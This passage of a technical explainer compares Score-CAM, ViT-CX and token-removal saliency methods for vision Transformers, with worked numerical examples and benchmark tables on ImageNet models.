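Weighting by logits can also make the map for one class highlight another. Wang and colleagues show this with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. When they used logits as weights, the map for the cat highlighted both animals, and when they used values after the softmax, it highlighted only the cat. A possible reason is that the logits for "dog" and "cat" both rise when the image shows any furry animal. Suppose the masked image showing the dog has logits of 9 for "dog" and 6 for "cat", and the one showing the cat has 2 and 5. The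 "cat" logit is higher for the dog's region, so that region would get more weight in the map for the cat. If these were the only two classes, the softmax would give "cat" a probability of 0.05 for the dog's region and 0.95 for the cat's, so the cat's region would get more weight.

For another of their photographs, VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" only 0.2%, yet Score-CAM's heatmap for each class still highlighted the right animal. This can happen because a mask that hides the dog also removes the competing evidence, so the probability of "tiger cat" can rise far above 0.2%.

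Programs implement the weights differently. The open-source library pytorch-grad-cam follows the algorithm of Wang and colleagues by applying a softmax across the feature maps to the model's outputs for the class, but it leaves out the baseline. Most ready-made classifiers output logits, so a user who doesn't convert them to probabilities gets the concentrated weights. InterpretDL, another open-source library, multiplies each feature map by the class probability, with no softmax across maps and no baseline. In the dog example its weights would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which keeps the nine-to-one ratio between the largest and smallest. Its code also has the final ReLU commented out. All of these versions are called Score-CAM, so reproducing a heatmap requires knowing which program made it as well as which paper it follows.

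### The original test on VGG-16

Wang and colleagues compared Score-CAM with other methods on 2,000 randomly selected ImageNet validation images. For each image, they set half of the saliency map's pixels to zero, multiplied the image by the map, and compared the resulting class score with that of the original image.

They summarised the results with two measures. The average drop is the mean percentage by which the score falls, counting a rise as zero. The average increase is the percentage of images whose score rises. Suppose one image's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5%, and the average increase is 50%. A good map should have a low average drop and a high average increase, because the regions it highlights should be enough for the prediction, and hiding a distracting background may raise the score.

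Score-CAM's average drop was 31.5%, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 47.0% for RISE. Its average increase was 30.6%, compared with 19.6% for Grad-CAM and 14.0% for RISE. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that combines the gradients differently, had the closest average drop to Score-CAM's, at 45.5%.

These differences are large, but the test suits Score-CAM particularly well because the method chooses its weights by masking the image and reading the class score. The experiment also predates ViTs and depends on a property of VGG-16's feature maps, where a zero means that the network did not find the pattern at that location.

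### Turning tokens back into feature maps

To apply Score-CAM to ViT-B/16, one removes the class token from a layer's output and lays out the other 196 tokens row by row on the 14 by 14 grid. The rest of the algorithm then runs as before, with 768 feature maps and therefore 768 masks.

The code is only a few lines long, but it depends on the model. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for pytorch-grad-cam, uses a ViT with 145 tokens, made up of one class token and a 12 by 12 grid. Swin Transformer has no class token. According to the pytorch-grad-cam GitHub page, the base version of Swin typically ends with 49 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, which form a 7 by 7 grid. Some versions of DeiT have a second extra token for learning from another network's predictions, and the code has to remove both extra tokens.

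If a program removes too few tokens, the remaining ones don't fit the grid, and it normally stops with an error. Removing the wrong token is more dangerous, because it shifts the heatmap by one cell, which is easy to overlook on a 14 by 14 grid. If the program keeps the class token and cuts off the last patch instead, there are still 196 tokens. But each remaining patch moves one cell to the right, or to the start of the next row if it was at the end of its own. The top left corner of the heatmap then shows the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

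### Which layer to take the maps from

In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the places in a Transformer layer that could supply feature maps. Four of them are the normalised tokens entering the attention step, those entering the MLP, the MLP's output, and the whole layer's output after the residual connection. All four have a vector for each token, so one can rearrange any of them into a grid. Two others, the attention weights and each head's output before the layer joins the heads, come from inside the attention step.

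The first of these, the tokens entering the attention step, is a common choice and the one used in pytorch-grad-cam's ViT example. Wall and colleagues write that these tokens don't yet reflect relationships between patches, but that is only true in the first layer. Tokens entering the twelfth layer have already been through eleven attention steps.

In a ViT with a class token, the final patch outputs play no part in the prediction. Grad-CAM gives a blank heatmap for them, which makes the bad choice of layer obvious. Score-CAM would still produce a heatmap that looks like any other. It would rearrange the outputs into 768 maps and turn them into masks, and each masked image would get a different class score because the masks change the pixels.

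Cheng (2025) describes these final patch tokens as untrained. The training error depends only on the class token's final output, so training does not push the patches' final outputs towards any particular form. They may still follow the outlines of objects, since they come from tokens that were useful one layer earlier, and that can be enough for a mask. On a ViT, the feature maps are best treated as proposals for regions to test, while the forward pass on the masked image provides the evidence that a region matters.

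Xie and colleagues make their masks for ViT-B from patch embeddings at the output of the last layer's attention module, after which those embeddings can no longer affect the class token. For Swin-B, a Swin Transformer of about the same size, they use the last layer of the second-to-last stage, which gives a 14 by 14 grid, finer than the 7 by 7 grid in pytorch-grad-cam's example. Swin averages its final patch tokens to make a prediction, so those tokens do affect the result, and the reason to avoid them is their coarse grid.

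Maps from an early layer stay closer to individual patches, but they tend to represent simple patterns such as edges and colours. A mask made from edges keeps thin strips all over the image and may not show enough of any object for the model to recognise it. Maps from a late layer are more likely to cover whole objects. No formula gives the best layer, so one has to compare several with the tests of faithfulness.

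### Why a ViT's feature maps make worse masks

Score-CAM rescales each feature map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then uses the result as a mask. VGG-16's feature maps contain no negative values after the ReLU, so the mask hides the places where the pattern is absent. On a ViT, the coordinates of a patch embedding can also be negative, so the mask may hide a patch whose strongly negative value carries as much information as a positive one would.

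Suppose a coordinate is −3 on the patches of an object, 0 on its surroundings and 1 in the far background. Rescaling gives 0, 0.75 and 1, so the mask hides the object and keeps three quarters of the brightness of its surroundings, even though the coordinate is 0 there. Reversing the signs before rescaling would give 1, 0.25 and 0, which is a good mask for the object, but Score-CAM tests only the first mask. One could test both with 1,536 forward passes.

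This matters more because masks that hide the object can still score well and get large weights. Xie and colleagues found that when one mask removed the fish from a photograph of a goldfish and left the background, ViT-B/16 still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because the hidden pixels formed the fish's silhouette. ViT-CX adds noise to the hidden pixels to prevent this.

The final sum can make the error worse. Suppose an image contains only an object and a background, and there are two coordinates. The first is −3 on the object and 1 on the background. Its mask hides the object, but the silhouette is enough for the model to give a probability of 0.97. The second is 2 on the object and 0 on the background. Its mask shows the object, and the model gives a probability of 0.99. The softmax turns these probabilities into weights of 0.495 and 0.505. Adding the original values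 with these weights gives the object −3 × 0.495 + 2 × 0.505 = −0.5 and the background 0.5. The ReLU then sets the object to 0, so the heatmap highlights only the background. Adding the masks weighted by the probabilities, as in the general recipe, gives the object 0.99 and the background 0.97, so the object still ranks slightly higher.

Attention causes a different problem by mixing information between patches. A patch of sky can have a high value in a coordinate because the attention step copied information from the dog below it, and a class activation map would then highlight the sky. Score-CAM is partly protected because it scores the masked image, and a mask that shows only sky should get a low score for "dog". But it can only test regions that the feature maps highlight. If every map is bright on both the dog and the sky, no mask separates them, and the scores can't show which one the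 prediction depended on.

Score-CAM is also slow on a ViT, though still practical. Xie and colleagues ran a version of ViT-CX on DeiT-B with all 768 masks, and it took 8.2 seconds per image on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. Score-CAM needs the same number of masked images and less calculation for each.

### How often researchers explain these choices

Wall and colleagues examined how researchers handle the move from convolutional networks to ViTs. In April 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision Transformers. They kept about 550 papers from three collections: the open-access archive of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of these, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a ViT or a similar model. Wall and colleagues counted Score-CAM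 as a related method.

They read all 175 papers and noted how each one justified its method:

| What the paper cites or explains | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification of its own, or a ViT version that it says it follows | 26 | 15% |
| A work with a ViT version, without saying that it used that version | 18 | 10% |
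| Only the code of pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

These figures cover citations and justifications, so they don't show exactly how many papers left out the layer or another setting. A paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM paper may still name its layer, and one that cites only a library may publish its full code. The sample is also limited to three collections. Still, readers can't learn from a citation of the original Grad-CAM paper which tokens or which place in a Transformer layer the researchers used, because that paper is about convolutional networks. Wall and colleagues conclude that most papers don't fully describe the adaptation.

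They illustrate the consequences with a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classified correctly. For each of the model's 12 layers, they made heatmaps at six places within the layer, using two ways of averaging the gradients, and added one map of plain attention. This gave 12 × (6 × 2 + 1) = 156 heatmaps for the same model, image and class. Some highlight the dog, some highlight the surroundings, and some look almost like a negative of the expected map. Middle layers often gave more plausible heatmaps than the last layer.

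This is only one photograph, and a plausible heatmap may be unfaithful to the model. But it shows how freely researchers can pick the heatmap that looks most convincing, even without noticing. Although Score-CAM has no gradients to average, a 12-layer model still offers 48 sets of masks, because each layer has four places with one full vector per token. Choosing between logits and probabilities doubles the options to 96, and researchers must also decide whether to use a softmax across maps and what colour to give the hidden pixels.

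Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them in a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask or where to begin outlining an object. In those systems, an unreported setting affects the results as well as the reader's impression. The remaining 17 papers used the heatmaps for quantitative analysis or evaluation.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between explanation methods. Wall and colleagues quote a well-known paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, who used the class token's attention in the last layer as Grad-CAM's feature map because that was the best way they had found. A new method that beats such a baseline has beaten only one version of Grad-CAM, and another version might have done better or worse.

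### Score-CAM's results on ViTs

Xie and colleagues tested Score-CAM on three Transformers with 5,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. They also developed ViT-CX, so the figures come from a competitor's implementation. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion and the pointing game.

| Model and test | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM | RISE | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
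| ViT-B, deletion | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.234 | 0.291 |
| ViT-B, insertion | 0.471 | 0.456 | 0.581 | 0.571 |
| ViT-B, pointing game | 48.89% | 50.45% | 73.30% | 64.75% |
| DeiT-B, deletion | 0.439 | 0.250 | 0.366 | 0.380 |
| DeiT-B, insertion | 0.576 | 0.743 | 0.759 | 0.801 |
| DeiT-B, pointing game | 50.12% | 79.24% | 71.84% | 59.51% |
| Swin-B, deletion | 0.424 | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.448 |
| Swin-B, insertion | 0.641 | 0.693 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
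| Swin-B, pointing game | 69.65% | 88.46% | 75.07% | 69.65% |

On ViT-B, the brightest point of Score-CAM's map lay outside the object's box in more than half of the images. RISE did better on all three measures for all three models. That is a poor result for Score-CAM, whose main idea is that a network's own feature maps make better masks than random grids. But RISE has the advantage of usually using several thousand masks and correcting for pixels that happen to be visible more often than others. Grad-CAM also did better than Score-CAM in every comparison except insertion on ViT-B. Score-CAM had done better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but that experiment used different measures.

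Score-CAM's scores vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. Xie and colleagues give the scores for four photographs whose ViT-B/16 predictions they explained. For a vine snake, Score-CAM had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.598, nearly the same as ViT-CX. Its deletion and insertion scores were 0.532 and 0.553 for a goldfish, 0.634 and 0.535 for a head of cabbage, and 0.698 and 0.421 for a dogsled.

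The dogsled's scores suggest that its map ranked pixels in close to the reverse of their importance. Deletion removes the most salient pixels first and leaves the least salient until the end. Insertion with an inverted map, in which dark and bright are exchanged, adds those least salient pixels first, so it shows the same sets of pixels in reverse order. If both tests use the same blank background, inverting a map therefore swaps its two scores. The inverted dogsled map would have had a deletion score of 0.421 and an insertion score of 0.698, both better than the original's. Inverting the cabbage map would also have improved both scores, while inverting the goldfish map would have made almost no difference. Masks that hide the object and still score highly would produce this pattern, but so would other faults, such as a bias towards pixels that many masks happen to keep.

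It isn't certain how much of the poor result comes from using ViT feature maps as masks and how much from the way Score-CAM combines them. One hint comes from an experiment on DeiT-B in which Xie and colleagues removed the added noise and the coverage correction from ViT-CX, leaving a method that sums the masks weighted by the plain class score. It scored 0.339 on deletion, 0.686 on insertion and 67.56% in the pointing game, compared with 0.439, 0.576 and 50.12% for Score-CAM.

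Unlike Score-CAM, this reduced method still merged similar masks, which cut their number from 768 to about 70. Merging made little difference to the scores in the full ViT-CX, but it could matter more without the coverage correction, because it makes a large group of nearly identical masks count once instead of hundreds of times. The rest of the gap may come from Score-CAM's softmax and from its adding up signed feature maps instead of masks. Running all 768 masks through the general recipe, with plain probabilities as weights and no other changes, would separate these explanations.

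## ViT-CX: fewer masks, added noise and a correction for coverage

Like Score-CAM, ViT-CX turns a ViT's feature maps into masks and records the class score of each masked image. Xie and colleagues improve on Score-CAM by merging similar masks to save time, adding noise to the hidden pixels so that a silhouette isn't classified as the object, and dividing each pixel's total by how often the masks show that pixel. They also add up the masks, as in the general removal recipe, instead of the original feature maps.

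Most earlier methods designed for ViTs built their maps from the attention weights between the class token and the patches. Xie and colleagues object that these weights show how much the class token takes from each patch but not what the patch contains. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) makes the same point, noting that attention weights depend on the queries and keys but leave out the values. Masks made from patch embeddings avoid this problem and also work on models without a class token, such as Swin.

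In their paper, Xie and colleagues take the embeddings from the output of the last layer's attention module, but the example in their code documentation uses the normalised tokens that enter this module. The resulting maps may differ.

### Merging similar masks

ViT-B/16 supplies 768 masks, and many look alike. To find the similar ones, Xie and colleagues use the cosine distance:

distance(i, j) = 1 − (Mᵢ · Mⱼ) / (|Mᵢ| |Mⱼ|)

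The dot product multiplies two masks pixel by pixel and adds up the results, and |M| is the square root of a mask's dot product with itself. For example, three masks on a 2 by 2 grid, written row by row, could be A = (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0), B = (0.9, 1, 0.2, 0) and C = (0, 0.2, 1, 0.9). The distance between A and B is 0.01, and between A and C it is 0.80.

The clustering algorithm starts with every mask in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until the closest pair is further apart than a threshold, which is 0.1 for ViT-B. Here it merges A and B and leaves C alone. The average of each group becomes one mask, so (0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0) replaces A and B. The number of groups varies by image, and on ViT-B it averages 63 with a standard deviation of 11.

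The mean similarity between two ViT-B/16 masks (1 minus their distance) was 0.92 over the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. ResNet50 masks were much less alike, and Xie and colleagues advise against merging ResNet50 masks because that would lose too much information.

Two masks with unrelated patterns can have a cosine similarity of 0.92, because mask values are never negative. For example, if the values in each mask average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the similarity is 0.25 / 0.2725 = 0.92. Masks from a convolutional network have lower similarities partly because the ReLU sets many of their values to zero. Two unrelated masks that are each 1 on a fifth of the image and 0 elsewhere have a similarity of 0.2.

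The threshold can therefore merge masks with important differences. The mask (0, 1, 0.6, 0.4) gives the third cell more weight than the fourth and (0, 1, 0.4, 0.6) does the reverse, but their distance is only 0.03. Their average, (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5), weights the two cells equally. Subtracting each mask's mean before comparing them would make the measure stricter. In practice the loss seems small, since the maps scored about as well with merging as without it.

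### The goldfish silhouette

The noise is meant for cases like the earlier goldfish example, where hiding the fish only lowered the "goldfish" probability from 0.998 to 0.973. Xie and colleagues attribute the high score to the flat silhouette of the hidden pixels, since earlier studies had found that ViTs recognise shapes well.

Their remedy is to add random noise wherever the mask hides the image:

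εᵢ = (1 − Mᵢ) Z

Z is Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The factor 1 − Mᵢ applies the full noise to hidden pixels and none to fully visible ones. Adding this noise lowered the probability from 0.973 to 0.005 for the image without the fish, but only from 0.994 to 0.981 for another mask, which kept the fish.

Noise can also lower the score for reasons unrelated to the silhouette. To compensate, Xie and colleagues add the same noise to the unmasked image, measure how far its score falls, and add that amount back. With f as the class probability, the score of a mask is

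sᵢ = f(X ⊙ Mᵢ + εᵢ) + [f(X) − f(X + εᵢ)]

For the goldfish, this gives

fish hidden: 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012

fish visible: 0.981 + (0.998 − 0.986) = 0.993

The terms in brackets are tiny, so nearly all of the change comes from the noise in the masked image.

The formula assumes that the effects of the mask and the noise add up, so that noise lowers the probability for a masked image by as much as it does for the full one. Probabilities rarely behave this way near 1. In the first case, the noise lowered the full image's log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) from 6.2 to 4.7. The same fall of 1.5 would lower a masked image's probability from 0.50 to 0.18, a loss of 0.32, but the formula would add back only 0.007. The score can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. If noise lowers the full image's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 and the noisy masked image scores 0.85, the formula gives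 1.15.

The outline alone may not explain the goldfish result. The masks are soft, so a dark region usually keeps a faint copy of what was there. If the program applies the mask after normalising the image, a mask value of 0.05 reduces a pixel one standard deviation from the mean colour to 0.05. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 would hide that faint copy, but the border between the noisy region and the background would remain visible. The drop to 0.005 could come from losing the flat silhouette, the faint copy or both. Repeating the test with a mask rounded to 0 and 1 would show how much the outline contributes.

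There is better evidence that a mask's shape can reveal an object's class. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly and painted over the object along its exact outline. For comparison, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to the opposite corners of the image, which hides the same area but destroys the shape. The broken masks uncover parts of the object, so accuracy should be much higher with them. For classes with distinctive outlines, such as sunglasses and obelisks, this gain was much smaller with black or grey paint than with a method that keeps the network from processing the hidden region. In some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy was higher with the object-shaped mask.

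Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that colour may have contributed, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. The experiment also shows that the problem isn't limited to ViTs. The position of a gap can also reveal the class, as in the retraining experiment by Covert and colleagues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives a simple example in which objects are on the left in one class and on the right in another.

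Balasubramanian and Feizi also warn that slight noise has the same weakness as blurring, since the model may still be using what is underneath. This is mostly not a problem for ViT-CX, because the mask removes the content and the noise only covers what is left. However, ViT-CX draws new noise for each mask, so two runs on the same image can produce slightly different maps.

### Dividing by coverage

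The general recipe adds up the scores of the masks that show a pixel. If every mask scored exactly 1, the heatmap would still have bright and dark areas, but they would only reflect how many masks show each pixel, not what the model uses.

The coverage frequency of a pixel x is its average value over all K masks:

ρ(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ Mᵢ(x)

To see how coverage enters the saliency map, split each mask's score into the mean score μ and a difference βᵢ, so that sᵢ = μ + βᵢ. The pixel's total becomes

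S(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ Mᵢ(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ Mᵢ(x) + μ K ρ(x)

The first part compares the masks with one another, which an explanation needs to do. The second part is coverage multiplied by a constant. If most scores are close to 1, the differences between them are small and the second part dominates. Xie and colleagues call the resulting error pixel coverage bias. In their dogsled example, the uncorrected map looked almost the same as the map of coverage frequencies.

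The correction divides the total by the coverage frequency:

S(x) / ρ(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ Mᵢ(x) / ρ(x) + μ K

The second part is now the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes it. The corrected value is K times the average score of the masks, with each mask weighted by how much of the pixel it shows.

Suppose three masks score 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. Pixel a is visible only in the first, and pixel b only in the other two. The uncorrected totals are 0.98 for a and 0.96 + 0.94 = 1.90 for b, so b looks almost twice as important, even though the highest-scoring mask hides it. The coverage frequencies are 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. Dividing each total by its coverage frequency gives 2.94 for a and 2.85 for b, so a now ranks higher. These values are three times the pixels' average scores of 0.98 and 0.95.

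RISE makes the same division, but the division matters less there. Its random masks cover every pixel about equally often, so it only corrects the chance differences in coverage that come from using a limited number of masks. Masks made from feature maps follow the contents of the image, so using more of them would not even out their coverage.

After rescaling, pixel a gets 1 and pixel b gets 0. On the heatmap, a looks decisive and b irrelevant, but the average scores of the masks containing them differed by only 0.03. If another draw of noise lowered the first mask's score from 0.98 to 0.94, a's value would fall to 2.82 and the two pixels would swap places. Rescaling can therefore turn small random differences into a map with strong contrast. It helps to print the range of average scores next to the map, and to repeat the run with new noise to check that the bright regions stay in place.

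Division also gives full weight to pixels that the masks barely show. A pixel with a value of 0.01 in the first mask and 0 in the others would get 0.0098 / 0.0033 = 2.94, the same as pixel a, which the first mask shows completely. ViT-CX assigns 0 to a pixel that no mask covers. In the example, such a pixel would set the bottom of the scale and raise b from 0 to 0.97, removing almost all contrast between a and b. With some 60 soft masks, pixels with no coverage should be rare, but a few poorly covered ones can still distort the colours.

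### When several regions are each enough

Coverage does the most harm when most masks score near 1. Xie and colleagues link this situation to causal overdetermination, where several separate regions are each enough for the prediction. They take the term from *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021), which explains it with the example of a firing squad in which several soldiers shoot at once and any one of the shots would have been enough to kill the prisoner.

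In a strict test, White and colleagues had a generative model produce a healthy version of a chest X-ray that showed fluid around the lung. They then swapped individual segments between the two images and fitted a formula that predicts the probability of disease from the segments present. In one example, the healthy version had log-odds of −4.9, a probability of about 0.01. Putting back segment 9 alone added 11.7, giving log-odds of 6.8 and a probability of 0.999. Segment 11 alone also took the probability above their threshold of 0.99, so by the formula's estimate either segment was enough for the diagnosis.

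The evidence from ViTs is less direct. Xie and colleagues found that the mean mask score on ViT-B/16 was above 0.9 for 20.95% of ImageNet's validation images, but the mean can be high without several separate regions each being enough for the prediction. If every mask shows the same dog's face along with different parts of the lawn, every mask will score well, although only the face is enough. Scores may also stay high because a soft mask dims an object without hiding it. The figure is best read as the share of images for which uncorrected maps are likely to go wrong.

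The average variance of the scores in these images was 0.036, which Xie and colleagues call small. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19, which is large for scores that average more than 0.9. If 96% of an image's masks scored 0.98 and the rest scored 0, the variance would be 0.037. The corrected map of such an image may depend largely on a few low-scoring masks, and differences of that size are unlikely to be random noise.

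*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) counted separate regions directly. Its program, MultEx, uncovers a circular region of an otherwise blank image and enlarges or moves it until the model gives the original class. It then reduces the region to the pixels needed for that class and looks for other regions that don't overlap. Under the stricter of two settings, the model's confidence on a region must also reach 90% of its original confidence.

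In this setting, MultEx found at least two separate regions in 1,871 of 3,923 ImageNet images (48%) for ResNet50. With no minimum confidence, it found them in 3,590 images (92%). The regions were small, covering about 8% of the image on average. Some were also informative about errors. In a photograph classified as "racket", part of the tennis player's shorts was enough for ResNet50 to predict that class, with slightly higher confidence than the parts containing the racket.

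ViT-B/32, a Transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, had fewer separate sufficient regions than ResNet50. Overdetermination in the strict sense is common in image classifiers, but these results give no reason to think it is more common in ViTs. A ViT can keep its prediction when many scattered patches are removed, yet still need evidence from several parts of the object at once.

Training also seems to matter. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) searched for the smallest sets of patches that nearly preserved a model's original confidence. It found that distillation, in which a Transformer learns from a convolutional network's predictions, makes the Transformer more "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several sets of evidence is more likely to be enough for its prediction. One of the three models that Xie and colleagues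 tested, DeiT-B/16-Distill, was trained this way, so the coverage correction may help a plain ViT less than it helped that model.

### The full procedure and its cost

For an image X and a chosen class, by default the one with the highest probability, ViT-CX works as follows:

1. Run the model on X, record the class probability and store the patch embeddings from the chosen layer.
2. Turn the embeddings into masks as in Score-CAM.
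3. Merge masks with a cosine distance below the threshold and average each group, which leaves K masks.
4. For each mask, draw noise, weight it by 1 − Mᵢ, and run the model on the masked image with this noise and on the full image with the same noise.
5. Calculate the score sᵢ of each mask.
6. Add up the masks weighted by their scores, divide by the coverage frequency at each pixel, and rescale the result for display.

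This takes two forward passes per mask and one for the original image, or 2K + 1 in total. ViT-B averages 63 masks, which require 127 passes. Without merging, its 768 masks would require 1,537. Score-CAM needs only one pass per mask but doesn't merge masks, so it takes about six times as many passes as ViT-CX on this model.

Each mask needs its own second pass, because the noise added to the full image depends on the mask. The method could skip this pass and use the noisy masked image's probability directly. On the goldfish, this would have changed the two scores only from 0.012 and 0.993 to 0.005 and 0.981. The compensation matters more for images where noise alone lowers the prediction substantially, but the assumption that the effects add up is also least reliable for those images.

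### Results on three Transformers

Xie and colleagues tested ViT-CX on the same 5,000 ImageNet images and three Transformers as Score-CAM. They used a threshold of 0.1 for ViT-B and DeiT-B and 0.05 for Swin-B, which left an average of 63 masks for ViT-B, 70 for DeiT-B and 95 for Swin-B. They compared ViT-CX with eleven other methods, including Smooth-Grad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and TAM, which combines attention weights with gradients. The table shows ViT-CX next to its best competitor on each test.

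| Model and test | ViT-CX | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, deletion (lower is better) | 0.161 | 0.174 (Smooth-Grad) |
| ViT-B, insertion | 0.620 | 0.581 (RISE) |
| ViT-B, pointing game | 86.42% | 77.87% (TAM) |
| DeiT-B, deletion (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.231 (Smooth-Grad) |
| DeiT-B, insertion | 0.802 | 0.801 (Occlusion) |
| DeiT-B, pointing game | 86.93% | 79.24% (Grad-CAM) |
| Swin-B, deletion (lower is better) | 0.271 | 0.356 (Grad-CAM) |
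| Swin-B, insertion | 0.761 | 0.752 (Occlusion) |
| Swin-B, pointing game | 92.31% | 88.46% (Grad-CAM) |

ViT-CX came first in all nine comparisons, but on DeiT-B insertion it barely beat Occlusion, the sliding-square method from 2013. Its lead in the pointing game was larger, at 4 to 9 percentage points.

Unlike the other methods, ViT-CX did well on all three tests. Smooth-Grad came second on deletion for ViT-B and DeiT-B, but its highest point lay inside the object's box in only 17% and 31% of images, respectively. Occlusion nearly matched ViT-CX on insertion for DeiT-B but did much worse on deletion. Xie and colleagues were testing their own method, and comparisons by other researchers, including some on larger ViTs, gave more mixed results.

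### Which of the repairs matter

Xie and colleagues removed the three repairs one at a time on DeiT-B to separate their effects. They also replaced the masks with 5,000 random ones. The times are averages per image.

| Version | Masks | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ViT-CX | 70 | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.93% | 1.15 s |
| No merging | 768 | 0.232 | 0.810 | 85.52% | 8.23 s |
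| Random masks | 5,000 | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.12% | 77.78 s |
| No noise | 70 | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.78% | 0.98 s |
| No coverage correction | 70 | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.37% | 1.12 s |
| No noise or coverage correction | 70 | 0.339 | 0.686 | 67.56% | 0.95 s |

Merging masks made the method seven times as fast. The insertion score got slightly worse, while the deletion and pointing game scores improved slightly, so the coarse similarity measure did no visible harm on average. It may still do harm on individual images, particularly those with two small objects that only a few masks separate.

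The coverage correction made a bigger difference than the noise on all three tests, and it added 0.03 seconds. Removing it worsened the deletion score by 0.092, against 0.070 for the noise. Removing both worsened the score by 0.128, a little less than the sum of 0.162, so the two mostly fix different errors. The version without noise also leaves out the second forward pass and its compensating term, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that term from the effect of the noise.

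The comparison with random masks helps to explain why Score-CAM did so badly on ViTs. With the noise and the coverage correction, 768 masks made from feature maps beat 5,000 random masks on every test. So a ViT's feature maps make good masks, at least on this model, as long as the method scores them carefully and corrects for coverage. Random masks gained little from the same treatment. The version with random masks did better than RISE on the same model on deletion and in the pointing game, but worse on insertion.

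Xie and colleagues ran these comparisons only on the model with distillation. They also report that ViT-CX's maps change when they alter the model's parameters. This is a minimum requirement, because a map that stayed the same would show only the image's contents.

### What makes the explanation "causal"

The paper's full title calls ViT-CX a causal explanation of vision Transformers. The term is justified because the method intervenes on the image, changing pixels while keeping the model fixed, and measures how the output changes. Any difference in output between two forward passes must come from the difference between the two images, while an attention weight or a feature map can only suggest that a region matters.

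Chockler and colleagues set out the causal model behind this kind of test. It has two levels, the pixels and the model's output, and the output is a function of the pixels. They treat the pixels as causally independent of one another because covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels of its eye, even though the two usually appear together. The function includes everything inside the network, so a method that works at this level can establish that hiding a region changes the prediction, but not which layers or attention heads are responsible.

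The same framework also has a stricter definition of a cause than a high mask score. A set of pixels is a cause if changing it changes the classification, possibly with some other pixels held at their actual values, and no smaller part of the set is enough. A pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest such set that contains it. In the earlier example of two patches that each show a dog's face, the prediction is lost only if both change, so each patch has a responsibility of 1/2. In the bicycle example, changing either wheel is enough, so each has a responsibility of 1. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two models, whereas the Shapley value was 0.5 in both cases. Calculating responsibility exactly for a real image is intractable, so MultEx approximates it.

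ViT-CX intervenes on whole masks and gives each pixel the average score of the masks that show it, rather than calculating responsibility. A pixel can therefore receive saliency without having any effect of its own. For example, two neighbouring pixels with the same value in every mask get the same saliency, even if the model uses only one of them.

Averaging over masks can also hide how a pixel's effect depends on which other pixels are visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels is enough to produce that label, but adding just 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt".

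A newer method, *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), intervenes inside the network. It runs the model on a blank image and replaces the internal vectors of one patch and its neighbours with those from the real photograph, over roughly the first two thirds of the layers. The probability of the class then shows how much evidence those vectors carry. This tests the patch as the model has processed it in the context of the whole image, which painting over pixels can't do. But the vectors also contain information from other patches. The method stops before the last layers because mixing between patches there makes it harder to tie the evidence to a place in the image.

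## Removing tokens instead of masking pixels

ViT-CX adds noise because a hidden region is still part of the image, and the model can react to its colour or outline. With a plain ViT, one can remove the tokens instead, and Jain and colleagues found that this causes less missingness bias than blacking out pixels. Transformer Input Sampling removes a different half of the tokens each time, and Token Insight removes tokens one after another until the prediction changes. ViT-ReciproCAM sets tokens to zero just before the last layer.

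### Transformer Input Sampling

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues introduced Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) in *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling*. Like ViT-CX, TIS takes its regions from the model's own embeddings, but it turns them into lists of tokens to keep. On ViT-B/16, it works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and collect the patch embeddings from all 12 layers. With 768 coordinates per layer, this gives 9,216 feature maps of 196 values each.
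2. Sort the feature maps into 1,024 groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm that represents each group by its average.
3. For each average map, select the 98 tokens with the highest values.
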